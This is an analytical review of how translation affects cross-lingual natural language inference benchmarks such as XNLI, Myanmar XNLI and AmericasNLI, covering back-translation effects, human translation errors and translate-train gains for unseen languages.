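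But the same change lowered accuracy from 78.4% to 64.3% on pairs that depend on antonyms, and from 56.8% to 50.3% on pairs that require reasoning about numbers. RoBERTa showed the same pattern with back-translated English. Artetxe and colleagues don't explain the losses. Translation may blur the wording that such pairs depend on, so that a training example labelled as a contradiction no longer contains a clear opposite. Whatever the cause, a higher XNLI average does not mean the model has become better at inference in general.

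The paper calls the effect a translation artifact, but notes in a footnote that one could equally say the original English contains the artifact and translation reduces it. High overlap in entailed pairs comes from how annotators write hypotheses and has little to do with entailment itself. On this reading, English scores on XNLI are too high because models can use the shortcut there, and scores in the other languages are closer to the models' real ability. The two readings give the same transfer gap and differ only in whether the other languages are unfairly penalized or English is unfairly helped.

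### Other tasks

The effect is much weaker in question answering, where the model has to find the answer in a paragraph. In zero-shot transfer on MLQA, a benchmark in seven languages, XLM-R had an F1 score of 72.7 with the original English training data and between 72.2 and 72.9 with the four translated versions. F1 gives partial credit for answers that overlap with the correct one. On XQuAD, which has eleven languages, XLM-R scored 79.0 with the original data and 79.5 with the best translated version.

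Artetxe and colleagues attribute this to how the benchmarks were made. XQuAD's translators worked on questions and paragraphs together, and MLQA's translators could see the sentence containing the answer, so the wording stayed consistent. For translate-test, a machine translated the questions and paragraphs separately, and back-translated training data did help on MLQA, though by only about 0.6 points.

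The 2023 follow-up by Artetxe, Goswami and colleagues put a number on the mismatch for six tasks. They used English data in two versions, original and back-translated. With $T$ for training data, $E$ for evaluation data and the subscripts "orig" and "bt" for the two versions, their estimate is

$$\Delta_{\text{shift}} = \frac{\text{acc}(T_{\text{bt}}, E_{\text{bt}}) - \text{acc}(T_{\text{orig}}, E_{\text{bt}})}{2}$$

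The numerator is a model's gain on back-translated test items from training on back-translated data. Back-translation has two translation steps, and the formula assumes that each contributes half of this gain. The estimate was highest for NLI, so XNLI is an extreme case among these benchmarks.

The translate-train results also support the theory, though not consistently. Machine-translated training data raised XLM-R's average on XNLI from 80.1% to as much as 84.3%. It made almost no difference on MARC, a collection of Amazon reviews that customers wrote in six languages (60.6% without, 60.8% with). That fits the theory, since the reviews are not translations. However, accuracy also did not rise on XCOPA, a test of commonsense reasoning which is translated.

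### Is English really a poor source language?

In 2021, Turc and colleagues challenged the habit of fine-tuning on English, using mBERT and mT5, a Google model that covers 101 languages. They fine-tuned each model separately on XNLI's training data in each of its fifteen languages, then compared these source languages using their ratio that adjusts for the difficulty of each test language. Averaged over all target languages, fine-tuning on German scored 2.0 percentage points higher than fine-tuning on English with mBERT and 2.2 points higher with mT5. For Russian, the gains over English were 1.6 and 2.5 points. The German and Russian data were machine translations of the English data, so both models did better when fine-tuned on these translations than on the original text.

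The back-translation experiment offers a simple explanation. English was the only source with original text, and fourteen of the fifteen tests were translations, so English would come out behind even if all languages were equally good sources. On the one test that isn't a translation, English, every other source did worse than English with both models. (Fine-tuning on English would help there anyway, so this is only weak support.)

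Turc and colleagues suspected something similar and ran a control. They fine-tuned models on XNLI's test set, using either the human translations or their own machine translations, and evaluated them on the development set. The advantage over English was similar with human and machine translations: 1.5 and 1.4 points for Spanish, and 0.6 and 0.7 for Russian. They concluded that machine translation was not responsible. But XNLI's human translators had also translated premises and hypotheses separately, so the control rules out only effects specific to machine translation, not the loss of overlap between premise and hypothesis.

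The comparison of German and Russian with English lacks a control model fine-tuned on back-translated English. In the 2020 experiment, such a model did as well as those fine-tuned on Spanish or Finnish. That experiment used XLM-R, which may behave differently from mBERT and mT5, but fine-tuning on German or Russian most likely gave higher XNLI scores than English mainly because the German and Russian data were translations.

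The Basque data supports this. Heredia and colleagues fine-tuned the smaller version of XLM-R separately on the English training data and on machine translations of it into the fourteen other XNLI languages, then tested all fifteen models in Basque. On an uncorrected machine translation of the test, twelve of the fourteen beat the English model. On the corrected translation, six did. On the test written in Basque, none did. The English model scored 65.3%, the Spanish 65.0%, the German 63.5% and the Russian 62.2%. These margins are small for a test of 621 pairs, but the order is what one would expect if the other languages' advantage came from translation.

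Gains in question answering are harder to attribute to the use of translated training text alone. Turc and colleagues found that mBERT scored 2.8 F1 points higher on XQuAD's other languages after fine-tuning on Russian translations than after fine-tuning on the original English. That is several times the largest gain Artetxe and colleagues found from translated data with XLM-R on the same benchmark. With mT5, however, fine-tuning on English gave scores 4.2 points higher than fine-tuning on Russian.

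In a further experiment, Turc and colleagues compared source languages using only translated training data. They took Finnish training questions from TyDi QA, whose questions people wrote separately in each language, and machine-translated them into English, German and Russian. The tests were original text. With mT5, English was the best source, averaging 4.8 points above German and 10.2 above Russian over six other languages. With a version of mT5 that they had pretrained on much less text, drawn evenly from all languages, German and Russian beat English by less than a point. The source language does seem to matter in question answering, but which one is best depends on the model and how its developers pretrained it. These results therefore don't support the paper's recommendation to translate English training data into German or Russian first as a general rule.

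### Evidence from newer models

No published study appears to have repeated the five-way comparison with a model from 2025 or 2026, but the conditions for the effect still exist. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (Rizwan, Haider and colleagues, 2026) found that shared words influence the internal representations of language models at every depth and across architectures, including in models trained specifically to capture similarity of meaning. Word overlap also remains a cue to the label in new test sets. *SEA-NLI* filtered its pairs to make overlap more similar across labels, but a rule that uses only overlap still scored 54% on them (weighted F1), down from 57% before filtering.

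In the closest recent test, *Lost in Translation, Found in Other Benchmarks*, Keinan and Tsarfaty (2026) fine-tuned six generative models on 15,000 pairs from a Hebrew machine translation of MultiNLI. The models' scores on the matching translated test set rose by an average of 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1. Keinan and Tsarfaty also built five test sets from existing Hebrew datasets for question answering, summarization and paraphrase. On these, the three strongest models (two versions of Google's Gemma 4 and one of Alibaba's Qwen3.6) lost between 0.26 and 0.29 on average, while the three weaker models gained up to 0.19.

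This does not replicate the Spanish result, though it looks like a stronger form of it. The comparison is with the same models before any fine-tuning, and there is no run on back-translated English. The losses were also mostly on neutral pairs. The strong models labelled 59% to 75% of these as contradictions after fine-tuning, compared with 2% to 3% before. In the new test sets, a neutral pair combines a premise with a sentence from a different document, whereas MultiNLI annotators wrote neutral hypotheses for the premise in front of them, so the models may simply have learned a different convention for what counts as neutral. The result still shows that a large gain on translated test data can accompany a large loss on data from the language itself.

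*Is It Good Data for Multilingual Instruction Tuning* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2024) reached a compatible conclusion about training chatbots to follow instructions. Native and translated training data gave noticeably different results on native benchmarks and on tasks where the model writes text, but not on other kinds of test.

Back-translation has also been used on pretraining data. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) describes pretraining a one-billion-parameter model on 60 billion tokens of English back-translated through Spanish, and another model on ordinary English. Testing both on English benchmarks is meant to isolate the effect of familiar phrasing, but it can't do so perfectly because back-translation also loses some information.

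More recent work compares source languages for the solved examples in a prompt. Philippy, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When English Isn't the Best Teacher*, gave six small models four solved examples before each test item and varied the language of the examples, on seven benchmarks that include XNLI and SIB-200. English was the worst language for the examples in about 16% of cases, compared with the roughly 9% expected by chance with 7 to 18 languages per benchmark. Examples in the test language worked best in only 24% of cases.

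They also report a correlation of −0.93 between how well a language works as a source and how well models do in it as a target, and conclude that languages in which models do well are weak sources. But the correlation would be close to −1 even if all sources were equally good, because a language's source score is an average over all targets except itself. The score for English leaves out English, the easiest target, while the score for every other language includes it.

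## Translation errors in the Hindi, Urdu and Swahili test sets

Translating the premise and hypothesis separately lowers their word overlap, but more seriously, a translator can change the meaning of a pair so that its English label no longer fits. A model that understands the translated pair correctly is then marked wrong, and the lower score looks like poor transfer. *Translation Errors Significantly Impact Low-Resource Languages in Cross-Lingual Learning* (Agrawal, Fazili and Jyothi, 2024) reports that XNLI contains such errors and that they mostly affect languages with less pretraining text, such as Hindi, Urdu and Swahili.

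### Human against machine translation

Their diagnostic compares a model's scores on human and machine translations of the same English items. It requires a translation system but no speaker of the language. They used four versions of the test set for each of XNLI's fourteen non-English languages.

| Version | How the text came about | Language the model reads |
|---|---|---|
| Human translation | XNLI's professional translation from English | Target language |
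| Human translation, returned to English | The professional translation, machine-translated into English (translate-test) | English |
| Machine translation | The English items, machine-translated | Target language |
| Round trip | The machine translation, machine-translated back into English | English |

This allows two comparisons between professional and machine translation. In one, the model reads the target language both times, and in the other it reads English both times. Within each comparison, only the first translation step differs. If the model scores much higher with the machine translation than with the professional one, the professional translation probably contains errors.

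Agrawal and colleagues fine-tuned XLM-R on the original English training data and, in a separate run, on English back-translated through Spanish, as in the 2020 experiment. The table shows the percent accuracy of the model fine-tuned on back-translated English, with Google Translate as the translation system. That model scored 89.2% on the original English test.

| Test text | Spanish | French | Hindi | Urdu | Swahili | Mean of 14 |
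|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human translation | 85.9 | 84.5 | 79.6 | 75.6 | 74.7 | 81.7 |
| Machine translation | 87.0 | 86.6 | 83.5 | 82.9 | 78.9 | 84.7 |
| Human translation, returned to English | 86.5 | 84.8 | 81.4 | 76.9 | 74.9 | 82.1 |
| Round trip | 87.7 | 88.0 | 85.9 | 86.1 | 85.4 | 86.5 |

Replacing the human translation with Google's adds 1.1 points in Spanish and 7.3 in Urdu. When both translations are translated back into English before XLM-R reads them, the difference is 1.2 points for Spanish, 9.2 for Urdu and 10.5 for Swahili. XLM-R's weakness in Urdu can't explain this second Urdu difference, because here it reads only English. But the English comparison probably exaggerates the problem, because a word-for-word machine translation will often return to the original wording when translated back, which a freer human translation will not.

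The paper's own summary figures are harder to interpret because, for both Swahili and Urdu, they compare English text with text in the target language. Each figure is the round-trip score minus the better of the two human-translation scores. With the model fine-tuned on original English, the difference is 10.9 points for Swahili and 10.8 for Urdu.

In one Urdu item, a mistranslation causes a correct answer to be marked wrong. The English premise is "That was, that was a pretty scary day" and the hypothesis is "It was a relaxing day", so the label is contradiction. In the Urdu premise, the day is *khoobsoorat*, "beautiful". The translator seems to have read "pretty" as an adjective and dropped "scary". A beautiful day may or may not be relaxing, so the Urdu pair is neutral. The model answered neutral, but the test set still labels the pair a contradiction.

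Machine translation makes such mistakes too. In another item, a speaker finds it "nice with me working at home", which both the human translation and Google's render as working at home with the speaker.

### Relabelling by native speakers

To check the diagnostic, Agrawal and colleagues had native speakers label 200 random items in each of English, Hindi and Urdu without using the original labels. Two annotators worked independently, and a third stepped in if they still disagreed after a review. They did not do this check for Swahili.

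| Text | Original label recovered |
|---|---|
| English | 90.5% |
| Hindi, human translation | 66.5% |
| Hindi, Google Translate | 80% |
| Urdu, human translation | 60% |
| Urdu, Google Translate | 71% |

The two Urdu annotators often disagreed with each other, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.37 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect), compared with 0.64 in English, so their labels don't establish that 40% of the Urdu items are mistranslated. In most of these disagreements, one annotator chose neutral and the other did not, often because one was stricter about a detail the hypothesis added. XLM-R also matched the original labels on 75.6% of the Urdu test, more often than the native speakers did. It had learned the MultiNLI annotators' labeling habits from nearly 400,000 examples, while the native speakers had only a short definition of each label.

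Label mismatches in a translated test set can have causes other than translation. For the Slovak benchmark *skLEP* (2025), a native speaker relabelled 100 machine-translated entailment items and disagreed with the original label on 11. A second annotator attributed six of these disagreements to errors in the relabelling, three to wrong labels in the English dataset and two to translation.

How annotators are asked to check labels probably also affects the results. In *Lost in Interpretation* (2026), two bilingual annotators judged whether the original label was still correct after translation, for 50 items each in Chinese, Hindi, Arabic and Bengali, and rejected only 2% to 4%. Those are different translations, from several tasks, but accepting a given label is also easier than arriving at the same one independently.

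Comparing human and machine translation within one language is more reliable, since strict annotators would lower the label recovery rate for both. Native speakers recovered the label 13.5 percentage points more often from Google's Hindi translations than from the professional ones, and 11 points more often in Urdu. With 200 items per sample, each difference has a margin of error of about nine points. So the human translations very likely preserve fewer labels, but it is unclear how many fewer.

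### The gap of 2.7 points

Agrawal and colleagues report that the transfer gap falls from 7 points to 2.7. The 7-point gap comes from an average that includes English, and without English it is 7.5. The 2.7-point gap is a bigger problem because it comes from the round-trip text, which is given to the model in English. It mostly measures how much of an item's meaning survives two machine translations, and can't measure how well the model understands Urdu or Swahili.

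The relevant figure is the gap on machine translations in the target language. The next table lists the gap to English for each step, in points, calculated from the paper's scores.

| Fine-tuning data | Test text | Mean of 14 | Hindi | Urdu | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original English | Human translation | 9.4 | 12.1 | 15.3 | 16.6 |
| Back-translated English | Human translation | 7.5 | 9.6 | 13.6 | 14.5 |
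| Back-translated English | Machine translation | 4.5 | 5.7 | 6.3 | 10.3 |
| Back-translated English | Round trip (English text) | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.1 | 3.8 |

The top row shows results for the ordinary zero-shot protocol. Back-translating the training data removes about two points of the average gap, the effect Artetxe and colleagues found. Replacing the human test translations removes another three. The remaining gap is 4.5 points, a little under half the gap under the ordinary protocol.

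The last two rows help explain the remaining gap in Swahili. Both start from the same machine translation, but the gap is 10.3 points when XLM-R is tested on the Swahili and 3.8 when it is tested on that Swahili translated back into English. The machine-translated Swahili therefore contains most of the information needed for the right answer, but XLM-R fails to use it. In Urdu, the two rows differ by only 3.2 points.

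### Are machine translations simply easier?

Machine translations may give higher scores because they are more literal, not because they contain fewer errors. Translated text tends to be simpler and closer in structure to the original than text written directly in the language, and Keinan and Tsarfaty cite earlier findings that machine translation amplifies this. A model that learned NLI in English might do better on such text. In that case, the 4.5-point gap would understate the gap on text that people write in the language themselves.

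In *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence*, Du, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested 25 recent models on the same XNLI items in English, in the professional translations and in translations by a large language model. Average accuracy was 91.2% in English, 81.2% on the professional translations and 87.1% on the language model's translations. Hindi accuracy rose from 78.3% on the professional translations to 88.2% on the language model's, and Swahili accuracy rose from 80.0% to 84.4%. The experiment did not include Urdu. Du and colleagues think accuracy was higher on the language model's translations probably because they stay close to the English.

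However, Spanish and German rose by only 0.5 and 0.4 points, although both were still well below English. If literal wording helped in general, they should have gained more. Literal wording may matter more in languages that differ more from English, where a good human translator has to depart further from the original. With 100 items per language, the margins of error are too wide to say much about any one language, and Swahili's gain could be zero.

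Results in Basque are evidence against the idea that machine-translated text is inherently easier. Heredia and colleagues found that XLM-R, fine-tuned on English, scored 75.4% on an uncorrected machine translation of XNLI and 81.1% after professionals had corrected it. The machine translation had turned "No, I live off campus" into "I don't live off campus", and its errors most often turned an entailment or contradiction into a neutral pair. On *MultiLoKo* (2025), a test of local knowledge in 31 languages, models also score lower on machine translations than on human ones. Machine translations give higher scores only if they are good enough, so the diagnostic can miss bad human translations when the machine translations are equally bad.

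The gains in other languages suggest roughly how much literal wording could raise accuracy. Google's translations raised XLM-R's accuracy by 2.8 to 3.7 points in Arabic, Turkish, Thai and Chinese. The gains in Hindi (3.9) and Swahili (4.2) were barely above that range, while the gain in Urdu (7.3) was far above it. Agrawal and colleagues also used NLLB, an open-source translation system (with a different system for Chinese). These translations raised accuracy by 3.8 points in Hindi, 4.4 in Swahili and 5.8 in Urdu, but by no more than 2.0 in any of the other eleven languages.

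Native speakers also recovered more labels from the machine translations in Hindi and Urdu, and they have no reason to find English-like sentences easier. Literal translations may help them by keeping the details that determine the label, but for NLI, keeping those details makes a translation better. The evidence for errors is therefore strong for Urdu, good for Hindi and weaker for Swahili, where nobody checked the labels.

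### How much of the gap is left

Replacing the human translations of the XNLI test set with machine translations lowers XLM-R's average gap from 7.5 points to 4.5 with Google and to 5.7 with NLLB. The human translations therefore seem to account for two to three points of the gap. Based on Google's translations, they account for about half of the gap in Urdu, about two fifths in Hindi and less than a third in Swahili. These shares are too high if literal wording helps the model, and too low if the machine translations contain many errors of their own, which is likely in Urdu, where native speakers recovered only 71% of the labels.

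A gap of about ten points remains in Swahili with either system, so most of the Swahili gap appears to be real.

Bad human translations also occur in languages with plenty of data. Agrawal and colleagues ran the diagnostic on PAWS-X, a test of whether two sentences are paraphrases, and machine translation raised accuracy by 4.9 points in Korean and 4.4 in Chinese. They found no difference for Hindi on the question-answering benchmark MLQA. This suggests the problem is specific to XNLI's Hindi translations, though question answering may also be less sensitive to small changes in meaning.

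In *Mind the Gap... or Not?*, Peter, Vilar and colleagues (2025) found an even larger effect in MGSM, a set of 250 school mathematics problems that professionals translated into ten languages. GPT-5 initially scored 97.6% in English and 80.0% in French. The scoring program had misread French number formats such as "2.000", and fixing this added ten points to the French score. Correcting the questions added another 8.4 points, and the final gap was 1.2 points.

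The correction procedure favors high scores, because the team retranslated questions that most strong models had failed and repeated this until models could solve them. Even so, correction did not close the gap for every model. The smaller GPT OSS 20B scored 99.6% in English and 81.2% in Swahili on the corrected set.

### Myanmar XNLI

*Myanmar XNLI* (Htet and Dras, 2025) measures how correcting human translations changes the scores. It is a newer extension of XNLI that adds Burmese, a language XLM-R had seen in pretraining. Local language-technology researchers and students translated the 10,000 different sentences in the test and development sets and then revised one another's work, but many errors remained. For example, they had rendered "Indians" as people from India where the text could mean Native Americans, and had translated "the whole nine yards" literally. They had also spelled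 foreign names inconsistently, so the same person could appear under two names in one sentence pair.

Eight bilingual volunteers and two freelancers then corrected every file. The volunteers had grown up in Myanmar and had studied or worked in English-speaking countries. The experts rated 51.7% of the final translations as perfect, 39.5% as correct but somewhat unnatural, and 2.8% as wrong or incomprehensible. These figures may be generous because the experts were rating their own work. *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes a more detailed check, in which annotators mark each wrong passage, grade how serious it is and write a minimally corrected version.

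Htet and Dras also had four bilingual people relabel samples in English and Burmese. On average they recovered 71.25% of the English labels and 63.25% of the Burmese labels, and each did 7 to 10 points worse in Burmese. Because the same people labelled both languages, this eight-point difference is easier to interpret than the one between English and Urdu. The English rate is far below the 90.5% in the Indian study and the 85% in the original XNLI check, so recovery rates from different studies are not comparable.

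The correction raised accuracy for every system. The table gives results in percent for XLM-R Base, mDeBERTa and DeBERTaV3. mDeBERTa is a newer multilingual model pretrained on the same text as XLM-R Base, and DeBERTaV3 is the English-only counterpart of mDeBERTa.

| Model and protocol | First translation | Corrected translation |
|---|---|---|
| XLM-R Base, zero-shot | 68.1 | 68.4 |
| XLM-R Base, translate-train | 72.0 | 74.1 |
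| mDeBERTa, zero-shot | 73.9 | 75.7 |
| mDeBERTa, translate-train | 78.1 | 79.5 |
| DeBERTaV3, translate-test | 75.8 | 78.4 |

These gains, from 0.3 to 2.6 points, measure the harm from bad translations more directly than the comparison with Google does, because the corrected text is still a human translation. They are also net figures. For mDeBERTa with translate-train, the correction made 202 wrong answers right and 132 right answers wrong. Some of the 132 became wrong because the experts had chosen a synonym that the model handled less well.

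Translate-train, using training data from Google Translate, added 5.7 points for XLM-R and 3.7 for mDeBERTa on the corrected Burmese test. The English-trained mDeBERTa scored 87.2% in English, and translate-train reduced the gap between that score and mDeBERTa's Burmese score from 11.5 points to 7.8. Part of this gain may again come from training on translated text in any language. Fine-tuning mDeBERTa on XNLI's Swahili translations instead raised its Burmese score by one point, which leaves 2.7 of the 3.7 points for training in Burmese. The Burmese translations are newer and may simply be better, but the result differs from the Spanish one, where most of the gain did not depend on training in Spanish.

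XNLI's Urdu training data, a machine translation from 2018, also seems to be poor. Fine-tuning mDeBERTa on it lowered Urdu accuracy from 70.0% to 66.7%, while fine-tuning on Burmese raised it to 73.1%. Heredia and colleagues found a similar effect in Basque, where the model fine-tuned on Urdu translations was the worst of fifteen. Urdu's low scores under translate-train may be due more to the training text than to the language.

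Errors remained in the Burmese test even after the correction. Htet and Dras examined 100 pairs that both their basic translate-train model and their best one got wrong. They attributed 39 to bad translation or transliteration and 22 to ambiguous English or a doubtful label. Only 23 seemed to be model errors. The other 16 came from differences between the languages that even a good translator could not easily avoid. In one of these pairs, "films" taken by a spy plane became "records" in the premise, and "film" became "movie" in the hypothesis. Both translations are correct, but together they hide the entailment.

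## AmericasNLI: translate-train for ten languages absent from pretraining

XNLI and its Burmese extension cover only languages in XLM-R's pretraining data. For *AmericasNLI*, Ebrahimi, Mager and colleagues (2021) translated part of XNLI into ten Indigenous languages of the Americas, none of which were in that data. Quechua and Guaraní have millions of speakers, while Bribri, in Costa Rica, has about 7,000. The Otomí variety in the test set, from the Mexican state of Tlaxcala, has fewer than 100.

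### A translation of a translation

The team worked from XNLI's Spanish version because translators from Spanish into these languages are easier to find than translators from English. They took up to 750 pairs for testing and up to 750 for development. The pairs come from three of XNLI's ten sources (face-to-face conversations, letters and telephone calls), which the team judged relatively easy to translate without using Spanish words. Some Spanish remained because speakers often switch to it for certain topics.

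Every item is therefore a translation of a translation, and its label still comes from the English original. As a check, the team labelled the same 450 development pairs in Bribri, Spanish and English, and recovered the original label for 76.4% of them in Bribri, 71.6% in Spanish and 81.8% in English. The rate was higher in Bribri than in the Spanish it was translated from, so the second translation step probably did little damage. The team did not run this check for the other nine languages.

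### The 2021 results

XLM-R Base, fine-tuned on English, averaged 74.2% on the fifteen XNLI languages and 38.5% on the ten unseen ones, where guessing would score 33.3%. This 35.7-point difference is about three times the same model's transfer gap on XNLI (11.1 points). The lowest score among the seen languages (Swahili, 64.4%) was 21.8 points above the highest among the unseen ones (Nahuatl, 42.6%). With 750 items, each score has a margin of error of about 3.5 points, so the results for Aymara (36.1%) and Rarámuri (36.4%) could be due to chance.

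The two groups of languages differ in more than pretraining. The AmericasNLI items are a small sample from three sources, and most of the ten languages express in one word what takes a phrase in Spanish or English.

Ebrahimi and colleagues then tried two ways of adapting the model, continued pretraining and translate-train. In continued pretraining, XLM-R keeps learning to predict hidden words, now in the target language, before it is fine-tuned on English NLI. For translate-train, no existing translation system covered all ten languages, so the team trained their own on whatever pairs of Spanish and target-language sentences they could collect, from 3,883 pairs for Asháninka to 125,008 for Quechua. To keep the comparison fair, continued pretraining used only the target-language sentences from these pairs.

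The translations were terrible. Seven of the ten systems scored below 1 on BLEU, whose scale runs from 0 to 100. For comparison, Facebook's 2018 English-to-Swahili system scored 24.6. The systems scored between 0.05 and 0.33 out of 1 on chrF, which compares sequences of characters instead of words and so gives credit for long words that are partly right. The Shipibo-Konibo system turned one hypothesis into a single syllable repeated dozens of times, and the Guaraní system left one entirely in Spanish.

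The table gives accuracy in percent for XLM-R Base. The zero-shot and continued-pretraining columns use English NLI data. The last column gives results for the translate-train model trained and tested on hypotheses alone.

| Language | Sentence pairs | BLEU | Zero-shot | Continued pretraining | Translate-train | Translate-train, hypothesis only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quechua | 125,008 | 1.58 | 37.2 | 61.8 | 59.9 | 52.1 |
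| Guaraní | 26,032 | 3.26 | 39.5 | 52.4 | 58.9 | 47.6 |
| Nahuatl | 16,145 | 0.33 | 42.6 | 46.2 | 55.3 | 45.8 |
| Rarámuri | 14,720 | 0.01 | 36.4 | 39.8 | 42.0 | 39.5 |
| Shipibo-Konibo | 14,592 | 0.34 | 40.5 | 41.3 | 52.0 | 46.3 |
| Wixarika | 8,966 | 3.18 | 37.2 | 37.3 | 43.2 | 43.1 |
| Bribri | 7,508 | 0.54 | 39.7 | 38.1 | 51.4 | 43.7 |
| Aymara | 6,531 | 0.30 | 36.1 | 43.5 | 50.0 | 44.9 |
| Otomí | 4,889 | 0.01 | 37.8 | 37.0 | 36.0 | 35.8 |
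| Asháninka | 3,883 | 0.03 | 37.9 | 39.5 | 42.5 | 43.5 |
| Mean | | | 38.5 | 43.7 | 49.1 | 44.2 |

Continued pretraining raised the average by 5.2 points, mostly because Quechua, which had by far the most text, rose by 24.5 points and Guaraní by 13.0. The other eight languages gained 1.8 points on average. Translate-train raised the average by 10.6 points and helped every language except Otomí. Translate-test, which translates in the other direction, averaged only 40.2%.

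The team searched for better training settings only for translate-train, because the model often failed to train properly on the translated data with the defaults. The search used machine-translated development data in Aymara and Guaraní. Translate-train's lead over continued pretraining also disappeared with XLM-R Large, the bigger version of the model, which averaged 48.2% with translate-train and 48.7% with continued pretraining. But the translate-train average includes Asháninka and Otomí, where training failed and the model scored no better than chance. Without those two languages, translate-train led by 51.9% to 49.4%.

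### Why bad translations help

Exposure to words of the target language doesn't seem to fully explain the gain from translate-train. Continued pretraining also provides that exposure, through text that people wrote, but its average gain was only half as large. Ebrahimi and colleagues also machine-translated sentences from Spanish Wikipedia into each language and added them to the text for continued pretraining, doubling its size. This changed the average by half a point at most. Machine-translated text without labels evidently does very little, so the benefit of translate-train must depend on the labels.

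Spanish words are another possible explanation, because both the test items and the machine translations contain some. If the model were relying on them, fine-tuning it on Spanish should also help, but XLM-R averaged 38.0% after fine-tuning on XNLI's Spanish training data, slightly less than after fine-tuning on English.

The same run also tests the explanation that worked for XNLI, that training on translated text in any language raises scores. Fine-tuning on XNLI's machine-translated Spanish training data raised the XNLI average from 74.2% to 75.4% but made no difference on the ten unseen languages. Translate-train's ten-point gain on those languages therefore depends on training data in the target language, or at least in something resembling it.

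That leaves label cues in the hypothesis, such as the "no" or "never" in many contradictions. Even a very poor translation system may translate "no" the same way most of the time, and a model fine-tuned on its output can learn to associate that word with contradiction. Ebrahimi and colleagues tested for such cues by removing the premise. The next table compares average accuracy with and without it.

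| Model | Hypothesis only | Both sentences | Added by the premise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned and tested on English | 62.3 | 84.6 | 22.2 |
| Ten languages, zero-shot | 33.4 | 38.5 | 5.1 |
| Ten languages, continued pretraining | 36.2 | 43.7 | 7.5 |
| Ten languages, translate-train | 44.2 | 49.1 | 4.9 |
| Ten languages, translate-test | 40.2 | 40.2 | 0.1 |

Compared with zero-shot transfer, translate-train raised accuracy by 10.9 points when the model had only the hypothesis and by 10.6 when it had both sentences. Adding the premise raised accuracy by about five points under either method. On average, cues in the hypothesis that hint at the label could therefore account for the whole gain, though they may not, because a model that has both sentences need not rely on those cues. But these figures are no evidence that translate-train made the model better at comparing two sentences, which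 is what NLI is supposed to test.

The averages hide differences between languages. After translate-train, including the premise still raised accuracy by 11.3 points in Guaraní and 9.5 in Nahuatl. It added almost nothing in Asháninka, Wixarika and Otomí, so the 43.2% accuracy in Wixarika is little evidence that the model understands the language.

Quechua is the clearest case of two similar scores with different meanings. Continued pretraining reached 61.8% and translate-train 59.9%, but the premise added 17.4 points with continued pretraining and only 7.8 with translate-train. The model with continued pretraining therefore makes far more use of the relation between the sentences, a difference the total scores don't show.

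### Unseen in pretraining, but no longer new

Translate-train trains the model on almost 393,000 labelled sentence pairs translated into the target language, however garbled. Papers still call the language unseen because it is not among XLM-R's pretraining languages, but the score now measures how well the available translations can prepare the model for that language, rather than how well XLM-R handles a language it has never been trained on.

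In zero-shot transfer, XLM-R scored 37.2% on Quechua and 37.9% on Asháninka. After translate-train, it scored 59.9% and 42.5%. XLM-R was pretrained on neither language, but the Quechua translation system had 32 times as many sentence pairs to train on as the Asháninka system. Across the languages, translate-train accuracy correlated at 0.82 with the translation systems' chrF scores, but at only 0.37 with their BLEU scores. Languages with more parallel text tend to have both better translations and more varied training data, so the chrF correlation can't show how much improving translation alone would help.

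Continued pretraining, like translate-train, changes what is being measured. Both methods are useful for building a working classifier, but measuring the gap between seen and unseen languages requires either the zero-shot figure or a comparison in which the seen languages get the same treatment. When Upadhyay and Upadhya retranslated XNLI's training data, XLM-R Base with translate-train averaged 76.0% in the fourteen languages other than English, so the gap is about 27 points when both groups have translated training data.

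### Three languages with a translation system, seven without

NLLB, which Meta released in 2022, translates between about 200 languages. In *To Translate or Not to Translate*, Ebing and Glavaš used it to compare translation-based methods on 40 low-resource languages, including the ten in AmericasNLI. NLLB supports three of those ten: Aymara, Guaraní and Quechua. For the other seven, Ebing and Glavaš translated to or from the supported language whose structure was most similar, according to a database of language features.

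They also tested a round-trip method, which combines translate-test with fine-tuning on English back-translated through the target language, so that the training and test text have the same kinds of translation errors. The table shows accuracy in percent for XLM-R Large. The translate-train and round-trip rows also include the original English training data.

| Method | Three supported languages | Seven unsupported languages |
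|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 44.7 | 44.2 |
| Translate-train | 62.4 | 47.5 |
| Translate-test | 52.9 | 37.4 |
| Round trip | 64.0 | 39.1 |

The two groups were half a point apart in zero-shot transfer, 15 points apart with translate-train, and 25 points apart with the round-trip method. XLM-R had seen none of these languages, so the wider gaps come from the translation system. If a paper reported only translate-train scores, readers would see a large gap between Quechua and Bribri and could easily attribute it to the language model.

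Training on translations into a neighboring language gained 3.3 points in the seven unsupported languages, less than the 7.2 points that the crude translation systems of 2021 had gained in the same seven with the smaller XLM-R. A few thousand sentences in Bribri itself were apparently more useful than good translations into another language. A model that supports one language may also translate its close relatives poorly. *Exploring Performance Variations in Finetuned Translators of Ultra-Low Resource Languages* (2025) reports that the smallest NLLB model, which supports Paraguayan Guaraní, scored 13 to 18 out of 100 on chrF when translating between Portuguese and two relatives of Guaraní, Guarani Mbya and Nheengatu.

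Coverage also does not follow the number of speakers. Nahuatl has about 1.5 million speakers, but *Rethinking what Matters* (2025) lists it as missing from NLLB, XLM-R and mBERT. The gap may narrow soon, since *The Constitution Speaks Nheengatu* (2026) cites a new system, Omnilingual MT, for 1,600 languages. NLLB is still a common choice, and *Open Machine Translation for Esperanto* (2026) recommends it as the default for languages with little data.

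### How good does the translation have to be?

Ebing and Glavaš repeated the tests with Google Translate for the three languages it supports. Translate-train hardly changed, scoring 62.9% with NLLB and 63.1% with Google. Translate-test rose from 52.9% to 64.8%, moving from well behind translate-train to slightly ahead of it.

A likely reason is that translate-test has to translate the item the model must classify. If the translation loses a negation, the model cannot recover it. In translate-train, the test item stays as a human translator wrote it, and translation errors are spread over hundreds of thousands of training examples. Words that hint at the label would also stay useful after translation, since they only have to be translated consistently.

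The older results support this. After translate-train, XLM-R Large averaged 58.0% in the three languages with the 2021 translation systems and 61.1% with NLLB and no added English data. The comparison is rough because the training data was translated from Spanish in one case and English in the other, but three points is a small gain from a much better translation system.

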